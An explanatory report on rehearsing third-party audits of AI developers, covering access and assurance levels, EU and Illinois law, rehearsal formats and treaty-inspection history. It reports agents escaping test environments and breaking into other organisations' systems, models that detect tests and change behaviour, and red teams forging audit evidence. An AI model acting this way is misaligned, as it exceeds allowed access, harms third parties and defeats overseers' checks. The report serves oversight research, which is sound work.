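# Trial runs of third-party audits of AI developers

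## Third-party audits of AI developers and the access they lack

A third-party audit of an AI developer is an outside body's check of what the developer claims and does about safety, using information that the public cannot see. Financial auditors similarly read a company's private books and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. Audits of AI developers are much newer, and in most places no auditor has binding access, meaning access to people, documents, models or premises that the developer is legally required to give. Audit bodies, governments and companies have therefore begun to rehearse them. A rehearsal is any exercise meant at least partly to test the audit itself, from a conversation about an invented case to a first, limited audit of a willing company. What needs rehearsing depends on what the audit covers, what the auditor needs to see, and who can make the developer show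 it.

### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's work into two tasks. The first is verification, which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. The second is evaluating the developer's systems and practices against a standard, which may be the law, industry practice or the company's own published policy. The second task matters because a developer can pass verification by making only trivial claims, such as that it thought about safety before release. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they are not neutral on whether more audits are needed, but the distinction is still useful.

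In their account, an audit should cover the whole company. Auditors examine its models, including those still in training and those that only employees use, and the software around them. They also examine the computing hardware and what the company runs on it, the security that protects both, and how people inside make decisions, including who approves a release, on what evidence, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. A single audit may be limited to particular claims, models, activities and a set period, provided that its report states clearly what it did not cover.

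A test of one released model is narrower than an audit of its developer. An evaluator gets access to the model, runs a set of tasks and reports what the model did. The report may be correct and still mislead readers about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this can happen. The company may run riskier models than the one it submitted, such as research versions or internal tools with wider permissions. Somebody may relax a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model itself. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may do harmful work inside a program that chains many steps. Finally, a company may guard its public interface well but leave the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, open to theft, and a thief can then run the model without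 any of the safeguards.

The events of July 2026 show why audits should cover developers' internal activity. During an OpenAI test of hacking skill, an agent (a model that acts through software tools) exploited a previously unknown flaw in its test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The weakness lay in how the companies ran their tests, so an examination of a released chatbot would probably not have found it.

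### What an auditor may need to see

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, cover the narrower ground of testing a model for dangerous abilities, and explain what each kind adds to such a test. The main kinds are these:

- Querying a model: the auditor sends prompts through a software interface (an API) and reads the replies, preferably also from versions without the usual safeguards, since a refusal can hide an ability.
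- Raw reasoning text: the auditor reads the working that a model writes before its answer, which helps to separate a model that cannot do a task from one that declines to.
- Weights and checkpoints: with the weights an auditor can study the model's inner workings, and with checkpoints, the saved versions from given moments in training, can compare one stage of development with another.
- Training data: samples or full sets show what the model learned from and whether the developer has described it accurately.
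- Logs: records of training runs, tests and computing use let the auditor look for activity that the developer has not declared.
- Documents: risk assessments, incident reports, board minutes and release decisions show what the company knew and who approved what.
- Staff interviews: employees can explain how a procedure works in practice, which may differ from the written version.

If the auditor sees none of this directly, the developer may offer an attestation, which is a formal statement that a fact is true. The auditor may then publish the attestation.

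Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider who receives a model's log-probabilities (its numerical odds for each possible next piece of text) can work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who serves several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and interfaces that allow analysis without releasing the weights can contain most of these risks.

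In practice, outsiders get far less access than the list suggests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological knowledge, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An auditor who also wants board minutes would have the same weak bargaining position as these evaluators, who were only testing single models, and would be asking for more.

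### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to work on it, and combine the first two into three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator has minimal information and black-box access, which means sending queries and reading outputs. Charnock and colleagues think this may suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. AL2 adds substantial information and grey-box access, a partial view of the model's internals such as log-probabilities, and may suit a release with a marked jump in ability. At AL3, the evaluator has comprehensive information and white-box access, which means inspecting the internals in full and training the model further. Charnock and colleagues would consider AL3 for a step-change in ability, or where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

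The levels have a legal purpose. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The Code also mentions "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. This is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

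Brundage and colleagues use four cumulative AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit can support in a conclusion about a developer.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the audit can detect | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents; written statements; some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
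| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; computing records; interviews across several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
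| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor takes the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor largely does, and so can conclude only a little, for example that the auditors found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 auditor watches major decisions as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, where each side must allow for a rival that cheats whenever it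 can.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, but urged companies to pilot both.

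The first three steps of the two scales involve roughly the same model access, but deep access to a model supports high assurance about that model only. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model and no interviews still cannot tell who overruled whom before its release, or what other models the company keeps.

### Who can compel access

The strongest powers now in force belong to the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it demands access. In the first recital of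 Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission restates its power to appoint independent experts and to request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The law firm CMS reported that the draft regulation also covered access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

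So far the Commission has used only the milder of these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press and that investigations were possible, but that requests for information always come first.

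The Commission's power is limited in three ways that matter for auditors. It covers models, which is less than an audit of a whole company would require. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use it, so it doesn't help an auditor hired by the developer. Whether it covers internal testing is also disputed. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists consider the Act inapplicable to incidents in tests before market launch, while a Commission official argues that it can apply when a model breaks out and affects the EU market.

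Illinois has gone furthest towards giving a hired auditor a right of access. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. The Senate had passed it 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend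 on the result.

The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It does not say whether "materials" includes model weights, and it does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted version, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full one. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an auditor that is refused access probably cannot bring its own claim under it.

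Audit requirements are weaker elsewhere in the United States. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act as requiring a single audit when a developer becomes large enough to qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) states that neither New York nor California requires independent audits, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise calls Illinois unique. The law firms are more likely to be right about a statute, but their comparisons date from July 2026 and don't cover what later happened to two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act is a bill, and the Great American AI Act was a discussion draft when DLA Piper described it. Neither a bill nor a discussion draft gives auditors any rights.

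Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, NPR reports, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Anthropic had already announced an embedded evaluator that month, and OpenAI's chief executive had expressed interest in one. A signatory that changes its mind about what to show the auditor would break that promise, but the steps are voluntary.

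### What a rehearsal could settle first

Auditors and developers have a little over a year to work out what "reasonably necessary" means in the Illinois Act, such as whether it covers an early checkpoint or an hour with the engineer who trained it. An auditor and a developer could argue through such a request on an invented case to learn where they disagree. They could also find out whether an auditor who is not allowed to take notes or remove papers can still write the report the Act requires, which must describe the methods used and explain every material deviation.

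Other questions are whether the auditors would find a fault planted on purpose, how many days they would need, which documents they would wish they had requested first, and whether they can establish that the model they are examining is the one in use. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the Illinois bill because it would have private actors make highly subjective determinations. Two teams could test that objection by judging the same evidence separately.

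For the Commission, the open questions are more about organisation. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear whether so few people can choose experts, connect to a provider's systems and protect what they find there before the model is out of date. It is also unclear at what point the structured dialogue becomes a refusal if the provider stalls, and who decides.

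## Kinds of rehearsal and what each can test

A conversation is enough to answer some of these questions, but others require a working model, a site to visit or a real developer. Rehearsals therefore come in four kinds: tabletop exercises, dry runs, mock inspections and pilot audits.

### The four kinds

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented case without touching a real system. Emergency planners have used the format for decades. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes participants meeting in a classroom or in small groups to discuss who would do what, while a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. According to *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the facilitator can keep the scenario fixed or change it by handing out prewritten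 messages. In an audit tabletop, the participants would be auditors and a developer's lawyers and engineers, and one message might announce that the developer has refused an interview.

In a dry run, auditors carry out the full procedure on a test system and make no finding about a real developer. They write the requests, connect to the system, run tests, read logs and draft the report. The nearest equivalent in Grance and colleagues' guide is the functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated setting. Auditors can also practise a single step, such as reading training logs. FEMA would call this a drill. It advises that a drill needs clearly defined plans, while discussion can help people write new ones. Since few audit procedures exist yet, it usually makes sense to start with a tabletop exercise.

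In a mock inspection, people play inspectors and hosts at a site that is staged or that its owner has volunteered. Treaty inspectors have practised this way. The format resembles FEMA's full-scale exercise, in which organisers send people to the scene to act as if the event were real.

A pilot audit is a first, limited audit of a real developer that has agreed to it. The auditors run it partly to learn how to audit. It has no counterpart among the emergency exercises because it produces a real finding. A pilot is also an embedded assessment if the auditor's staff work inside the developer for weeks or months, as they did in the six-week pilot by the research nonprofit Transluce.

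Four questions separate the kinds:

| | Is the system real? | Is the developer real? | Do findings have consequences? | Does the inspected side know what is coming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | No | No, though a real company's staff may take part | No | It knows the topic but not the twists |
| Dry run | It is a working test system | No | No | There is no inspected side |
| Mock inspection | Only at a volunteered site | Only at a volunteered site | Not officially | It usually knows the date but not every question |
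| Pilot audit | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Mostly, because it negotiated the terms |

The consequences of each kind of rehearsal are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together and developers to have a chance to fix problems before publication, so a pilot audit may end with a problem being fixed privately. A mock inspection at a volunteered site could turn up a real fault. Hosts and inspectors should agree beforehand how to handle one, because inspectors who report it publicly have in effect carried out a small audit.

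Organisers can vary how much the inspected side knows. For example, they can withhold the date of a mock inspection to test whether inspectors who arrive unannounced are let in. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could already make surprise visits to data centres, limited mainly by the labour required. Organisers could use a mock inspection to measure that labour.

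A model is harder to surprise than a company's staff. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes models that can distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Auditors could therefore surprise the staff and still run tests that the model recognises. Apollo Research runs these tests commercially and wants deeper access, but the problem affects any audit that relies on rerunning such tests.

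### What each kind can test

| | Tabletop exercise | Dry run | Mock inspection | Pilot audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Partly: order of steps, who decides | Yes | Yes, for work on site | Yes |
| Scope | Yes, for its wording | Partly: time needed to cover it | Partly: disputes on the spot | Partly: only what the developer agreed to |
| Technical access | No | Partly: to the test system | Partly: to premises and papers | Yes |
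| Tools | No | Partly: accuracy, usually at small scale | Partly: tools used on site | Partly: fit with real systems |
| Auditor skill | Partly: judgement in discussion | Yes | Partly: interviewing, observation | Partly: nobody has the right answers |
| Developer's cooperation | No | No | Partly: hosts play a part | Partly: volunteers only |

A tabletop exercise can test only part of a procedure because nobody has to carry it out. FEMA's *Types of Training and Exercises* notes that a tabletop involves no equipment and no time pressure. Participants may agree that the auditor will "review the logs" without finding out that there are too many logs to read in full.

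The tabletop exercise is the best of the four for testing scope. In an afternoon, participants can try the wording of a scope clause against thirty requests, including ones that no volunteer would grant, and will miss only the cases that nobody thinks of. In a dry run, the organisers have built everything the auditors examine, so the auditors learn whether they can cover it in time but not what a real company might keep out of scope. A mock inspection adds disputes that arise on the spot, such as whether a locked room next to the server hall is in scope. In a pilot audit, the two sides negotiate the scope before they start, so they learn what one developer would accept, which may be much less than a law would require.

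Dry runs and pilot audits have opposite strengths for testing tools. The organisers of a dry run know the correct answers about their test system, so they can count how often a tool gets them wrong. But the system is usually small, and a method that takes an hour on a small model may be impractical on a frontier one. A pilot audit tests the tool on a frontier model and the developer's own record-keeping, but if the tool finds no problems, nobody can be sure that the result is correct.

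The same lack of right answers makes a pilot audit a poor test of the auditors. A team that finds nothing may have examined a careful company or missed the problem. Tabletop exercises also test auditors poorly, since a participant can talk well about an interview but conduct it badly. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *EP 1110-2-13*, a pamphlet on exercising emergency plans, prescribes a low-stress tabletop every year to familiarise people with their roles. Every four years, the Corps uses a functional exercise under time limits to test what participants can do.

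No cell in the cooperation row is a plain "yes". A company lawyer at a tabletop exercise can say that the company would hand over the documents, but this doesn't bind the company. Hosts in a mock inspection may obstruct the inspectors convincingly, but only because the organisers asked them to. A pilot audit shows real cooperation, but from a developer that chose to take part and can usually withdraw. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, but a company in a voluntary pilot may be able to avoid such conclusions by withdrawing.

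### One audit question in four rehearsals

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, reports that its new model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks. Larkfield's safety policy forbids releasing a model that solves 20 or more. The auditor wants to know whether Larkfield ran the safety tests it reported, and whether it ran them on the model it released.

To rerun such tests, an assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the Forum's large developers, acknowledges that the model version and documentation are often hard to get.

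In a **tabletop exercise**, the facilitator hands out Larkfield's claim. Halfway through, participants learn from a message that Larkfield tested a checkpoint and then trained the model for nine more days before release. Those playing auditors call the claim false, and those playing the developer reply that the extra training changed only the model's tone. Both sides would probably realise that they had never defined "the model", which could mean the exact weights or could include the filters and standing instructions around them. They would also see that the auditor should have asked for the record linking the tested checkpoint to the released version, but they would not learn whether real companies keep such a record.

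In a **dry run**, the organisers take a model with public weights, run the 100 tasks on it and write a Larkfield-style report. They then "release" the same model in half of the trials and a slightly retrained one in the other half. The auditors have to tell whether the released model is the one the organisers tested.

One way to check a reported score is to rerun the tasks, but scores vary by chance. If the model has a 15% probability of solving each of 100 tasks on any attempt, independently of the others, the number solved in one run has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 3.6. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5, so a reported score of 12 and a repeat score of 17 are compatible with an honest report on an unchanged model. With ten runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.6. A gap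 of five points would then be hard to explain by chance, but the auditors still would not know its cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small changes to the wording, or to the temperature setting that controls how random a model's replies are, can also change a score.

The auditors could instead compare statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's outputs that help identify it. Brundage and colleagues propose this check for AAL-2 audits. They caution that researchers don't yet understand the limits of such techniques well, and have barely studied whether they would reveal a changed filter or system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its model). A dry run would show how many swaps the auditors caught and how often they accused Larkfield when it had not swapped models, but not whether any real developer swaps models.

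In a **mock inspection**, one person plays the engineer who ran the tests, another plays Larkfield's lawyer, and the inspectors ask to see the records. The lawyer blacks out the checkpoint's identification number as a trade secret, so the inspectors cannot match the test log to the release form. The two sides might solve this, for example, by letting an inspector compare the number in each document on a Larkfield screen without copying either. The inspectors would also learn whether "Did you run these tests?" gets a less useful answer than "Show me how you started the run". They would learn nothing about real test results unless a volunteer site had supplied its own records.

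In a **pilot audit**, a real developer has made the claim, so the auditors can check whether it is true. They read the original logs, rerun a sample of the tests and compare the tested model with the one customers use. They may find that the tests ran as reported but that nobody recorded the temperature setting, or that three teams hold parts of the record. The auditors could conclude, as in an example Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-2, that they reproduced the company's own tests and that the company followed its release rules for that deployment. This conclusion would not cover tests outside the sample or models outside the agreement, and it would not show whether the developer would have opened the same logs for a release it had reason to hide.

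### Borderline cases

Many exercises about AI are not meant to test an audit, so they are not rehearsals in this sense. Some tabletop exercises prepare people for a crisis. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports on sessions in which criminals exploited a fictional model, FlowGPT, and participants debated when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. Other tabletop exercises prepare people to run their own AI systems. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) gives Australian organisations invented cases that show what can go wrong when they adopt AI without oversight.

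A voluntary assessment that publishes its findings can be both a rehearsal and an audit. In the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR called the work a "pilot exercise" and presented the process itself as one of its main contributions, so it counts as a pilot audit even though the findings concern real companies. An assessor who applies a settled method and does not plan to learn about the method is only auditing. Because this distinction depends on purpose, a company could relabel an embarrassing audit as a pilot afterwards. Auditors can prevent this by writing down before they start what they want to learn about their method, and by publishing what worked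 and what did not, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for pilots of the higher assurance levels.

An investigation after an incident, such as the one into the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, is not a rehearsal, because its purpose is to establish what happened. The investigators may still learn a great deal about access and evidence. In the system that Brundage and colleagues propose, a serious incident would trigger a review, so such investigations are part of the real audit. Auditors who want practice can run a tabletop exercise or a mock inspection around an invented incident.

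In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try out a product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The usual aim is to learn about the product or how the rules fit it. A sandbox with only that aim is not a rehearsal, even though it involves a real system and a real company, as a pilot audit does. If the regulator also uses the sandbox to try out a request for model access or an inspection procedure, that part counts as a pilot audit.

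OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Such exchanges are harder to classify, because each company is a competitor as well as an outsider, and testing a model leaves out most of what an audit of its developer covers. An exchange is a rehearsal only to the extent that the companies set out to try a way of working that independent auditors could later use. It could then test technical access and tools. It would be a poor guide to how well a developer would cooperate with an auditor, since each company can offer the other access to its own model in return, and an auditor has nothing similar to offer.

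### Rehearsing the audit and red-teaming the model

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how its safeguards fail. A red team might disguise a forbidden request, or press a model over a long conversation until it stops refusing. People easily confuse this with rehearsing an audit, which also involves outsiders and invented situations, but a rehearsal looks for faults in the audit rather than in the model. Grance and colleagues make a similar distinction in their guide for computer emergencies, where staff "test" systems but "exercise" plans.

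A red team that persuades a model to write working attack code has found a fault in the model. But if the team finds nothing, the model may be safe or the team may lack the skill to find its faults. A dry run on a model with a known fault can help distinguish these explanations, because the organisers know what a competent team should find.

Red-teaming also differs from checking a developer's own tests. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which assessors rerun or review what the developer did, from robustness work, in which they use their own methods, including attacks. Finding out whether Larkfield ran the 100 tasks is a matter of confirmation. A red team could show that Larkfield's model is dangerous without settling that question.

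An audit may include red-teaming, in which case a dry run of that audit would too. A red team can also attack the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to forge the evidence that auditors rely on, evade their monitoring and set up hidden systems. These attempts are a form of rehearsal because they test whether the auditors would notice.

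## Trial inspections before legal powers began in other fields

Before AI auditors faced the same problem, weapons inspectors and company regulators had to learn how to inspect organisations that did not yet have to let them in. Governments held practice inspections while diplomats were still negotiating the treaties, and two American regulators tested company reviews on volunteers. Binding access followed within months in some cases but never came in others.

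### National trial inspections for the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and lets an international body inspect its members. According to Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, negotiators agreed on the text in September 1992, states signed it in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The draft provided for routine inspections of plants that a state had declared, and for challenge inspections, which one member state could request at any site in another, declared or not.

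From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections under the draft chemical weapons treaty at their own military and civilian sites. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, analysed more than 40 of them for the US arms control agency. The Conference on Disarmament (1989), the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, published one of the most detailed accounts, which came from West Germany.

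The West German trial took place at a chemical plant that made one substance on the treaty's control list, along with about 30 other products. Government experts acted as the international inspectorate. They sent the firm a questionnaire and then visited on 24 January 1989 to agree on which pipes and tanks the inspection would cover, where they would take samples and how they would handle secrets. Five inspectors carried out the whole inspection on 9 February.

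The two sides sorted the firm's secrets into two tiers. Inspectors could read figures on quantities, but the papers stayed locked up at the plant. Inspectors never saw the temperatures, pressures and additives used in production, because these would not have helped them check compliance. The firm also hid the names of its suppliers and customers.

The inspectors still had two ways to check the firm's declaration. They compared the amount of raw material it had bought with the amounts of product it had made, sold and stored, since diverting a batch would have left a gap in the accounts. They also mixed samples from several points and tested the mixture for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. The management said the samples should contain none of these, so finding any would have called for an explanation, and a negative result would not reveal anything about the recipe.

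Everything matched the declaration, and the West German government called the trial a success but recorded some limits. A large firm could send a product through other pipes or make it elsewhere in the same complex. The accounts were convincing because a big company's records are so interdependent, which would not be true of a small firm's. Since the plant had declared everything correctly, the trial could not show whether five inspectors would have caught a hidden batch.

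Another weakness of the trials, Ross and colleagues pointed out, was that only citizens of the host country had taken part. An international team would need translators and more detailed procedures. Separate visits between the superpowers partly made up for this, with Soviet delegations touring seven American chemical sites on three trips.

### Britain's practice challenge inspections

Challenge inspections were harder to design because they could target a nuclear weapons store or a military headquarters. Britain's defence and foreign ministries held six practice challenge inspections over two years at government-owned sites, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament. The ministries wanted to know whether Britain could demonstrate compliance and still protect its secrets, and to draw lessons for the talks. A minister had told Parliament in 1989 that the trials would help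 negotiators draft effective provisions (Hansard, 1989).

The early inspections went badly. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) describes inspectors who struggled to get access at every stage. When they finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded more. Cooper was technical adviser to the British delegation, but he is frank about this failure.

The British response was random selective access, in which the host limits how much the inspectors see and the inspectors choose which part. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts let the inspectors pick 20% of the visible bunkers. The inspectors then waited while staff covered sensitive features inside, and checked that nobody carried anything out. At a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and again offered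 20%. Because of the covers and the 20% limit, the team, which included a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for.

Cooper argues that letting inspectors choose the zones in effect ruled out chemical weapons in all of them, since the hosts could not have known where the inspectors would go. This is too strong if a host is willing to gamble. If inspectors open 8 zones out of 40 and the host has hidden material in *k* of them, the chance that they miss all of it is C(40 − *k*, 8) / C(40, 8), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. The chance is 80% for one zone, about 31% for five and 8% for ten. The method is therefore much more likely to expose a large stockpile spread over many zones than material hidden in a single room.

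### Managed access step by step

Random selective access is one technique of managed access, meaning inspection rules that let a host protect secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The sequence that Cooper recommends runs roughly as follows:

1. Before any request arrives, the host decides for each sensitive site what it absolutely must hide. This may be one room, or part of one missile. The host also prepares fall-back positions between its opening offer and that limit.
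2. The inspectors arrive and hear a briefing, and the host makes its opening offer. The offer may be quite restrictive and still be enough.
3. Staff protect what they need to protect. They lock papers in safes, log off computers, turn off displays and put covers over equipment. The inspectors can accept a cover over an object that is too small to hold anything the treaty bans.
4. If the inspectors still have a reasonable question, the host moves to its next fall-back position, and so on until it reaches its limit.
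5. At the limit, the host looks for another way to answer. It may offer a random choice of areas, or let the inspectors use an instrument such as an X-ray device to find out what a munition contains without opening it.

After a challenge inspection, the treaty requires the team's final report to assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, so that other states can judge a refusal for themselves.

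Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, gives the lessons that a British official drew from his country's trial inspections. Hosts could offer at least some access to every building, however sensitive. When hosts did not know an answer, it was better to find it than to guess. Hosts who seemed too helpful made inspectors suspicious, because the inspectors felt they were being led. Inspectors learned to follow paper trails, prioritise the most worrying areas and not let the use of equipment dominate the visit.

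Governments later used the same idea for nuclear disarmament. According to the NPT Review Conference (2010), Britain and Norway rehearsed managed access in December 2008 at mock-up facilities in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed host and Britain playing an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons. They were also developing an information barrier, an instrument meant to confirm that a particular radioactive source is present without showing inspectors the detailed measurements.

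### How far the trials shaped the treaty

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex lists the measures that a host may use in a challenge inspection, including removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and random selective access. Cooper had listed all four in December 1990, almost two years before negotiators agreed the text, and some of the wording is nearly identical. Britain had also submitted a 25-page analysis of its trials, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, to the Conference in July 1990.

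British diplomats could have taken existing ideas to the practice sites, so similar wording alone would not prove that the trials produced the rules. Random selective access is the clearest case of influence, because Cooper explains that the British devised it in response to frustrated inspectors. The trials probably also made challenge inspections easier for defence ministries to accept, by showing that a nuclear site could withstand one. It is hard to tell how much this mattered compared with the end of the Cold War, which Walker says helped make the treaty possible.

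Other countries followed Britain's example. France held its first practice challenge inspection in June 1990 at an army ammunition depot and concluded that it needed more trials. The depot was not particularly sensitive, so the trial revealed little about how France would protect a sensitive site. Trials then moved from governments' own sites to private companies. CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a joint British and German paper from February 1991 and a British one from that June on practice inspections at civil chemical plants.

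The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* later gave international inspectors in Britain the legal rights of access, entry and unobstructed inspection set out in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Walker's *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (2024) explains that Britain does not normally ratify a treaty until Parliament has passed the powers to carry it out. The treaty's negotiators never settled some questions, including how inspectors should decide whether an old chemical weapon was still usable. The inspectorate eventually borrowed criteria for this from a few member states.

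Nobody had used the challenge powers by mid-2002, more than five years after the treaty took effect, although the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. According to Tucker, at least eight countries had held trial challenge inspections, all with teams of about ten people, though a large site might need far more. At his workshop, 28 experts worked through an invented case that called for 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying to the country each had only ten free seats per flight. A real challenge inspection normally ends after 84 hours, so inspectors on later flights could miss part of it.

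### Mock inspections for the missile treaty

For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the legal text came first. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 December 1987 and agreed to eliminate all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, President Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988 to carry out inspections and escort Soviet inspectors around American sites. The agency had less than six months to prepare.

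Its director, General Roland Lajoie, wanted mock inspections at all 31 American sites that the treaty covered. *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, part of the agency's official history, recounts that two of his colonels recommended a delay because several team leaders were unavailable and the logistics were not ready. Lajoie refused, and the exercise began on 7 April at Greenham Common in England. He ordered his staff to finish by 11 May.

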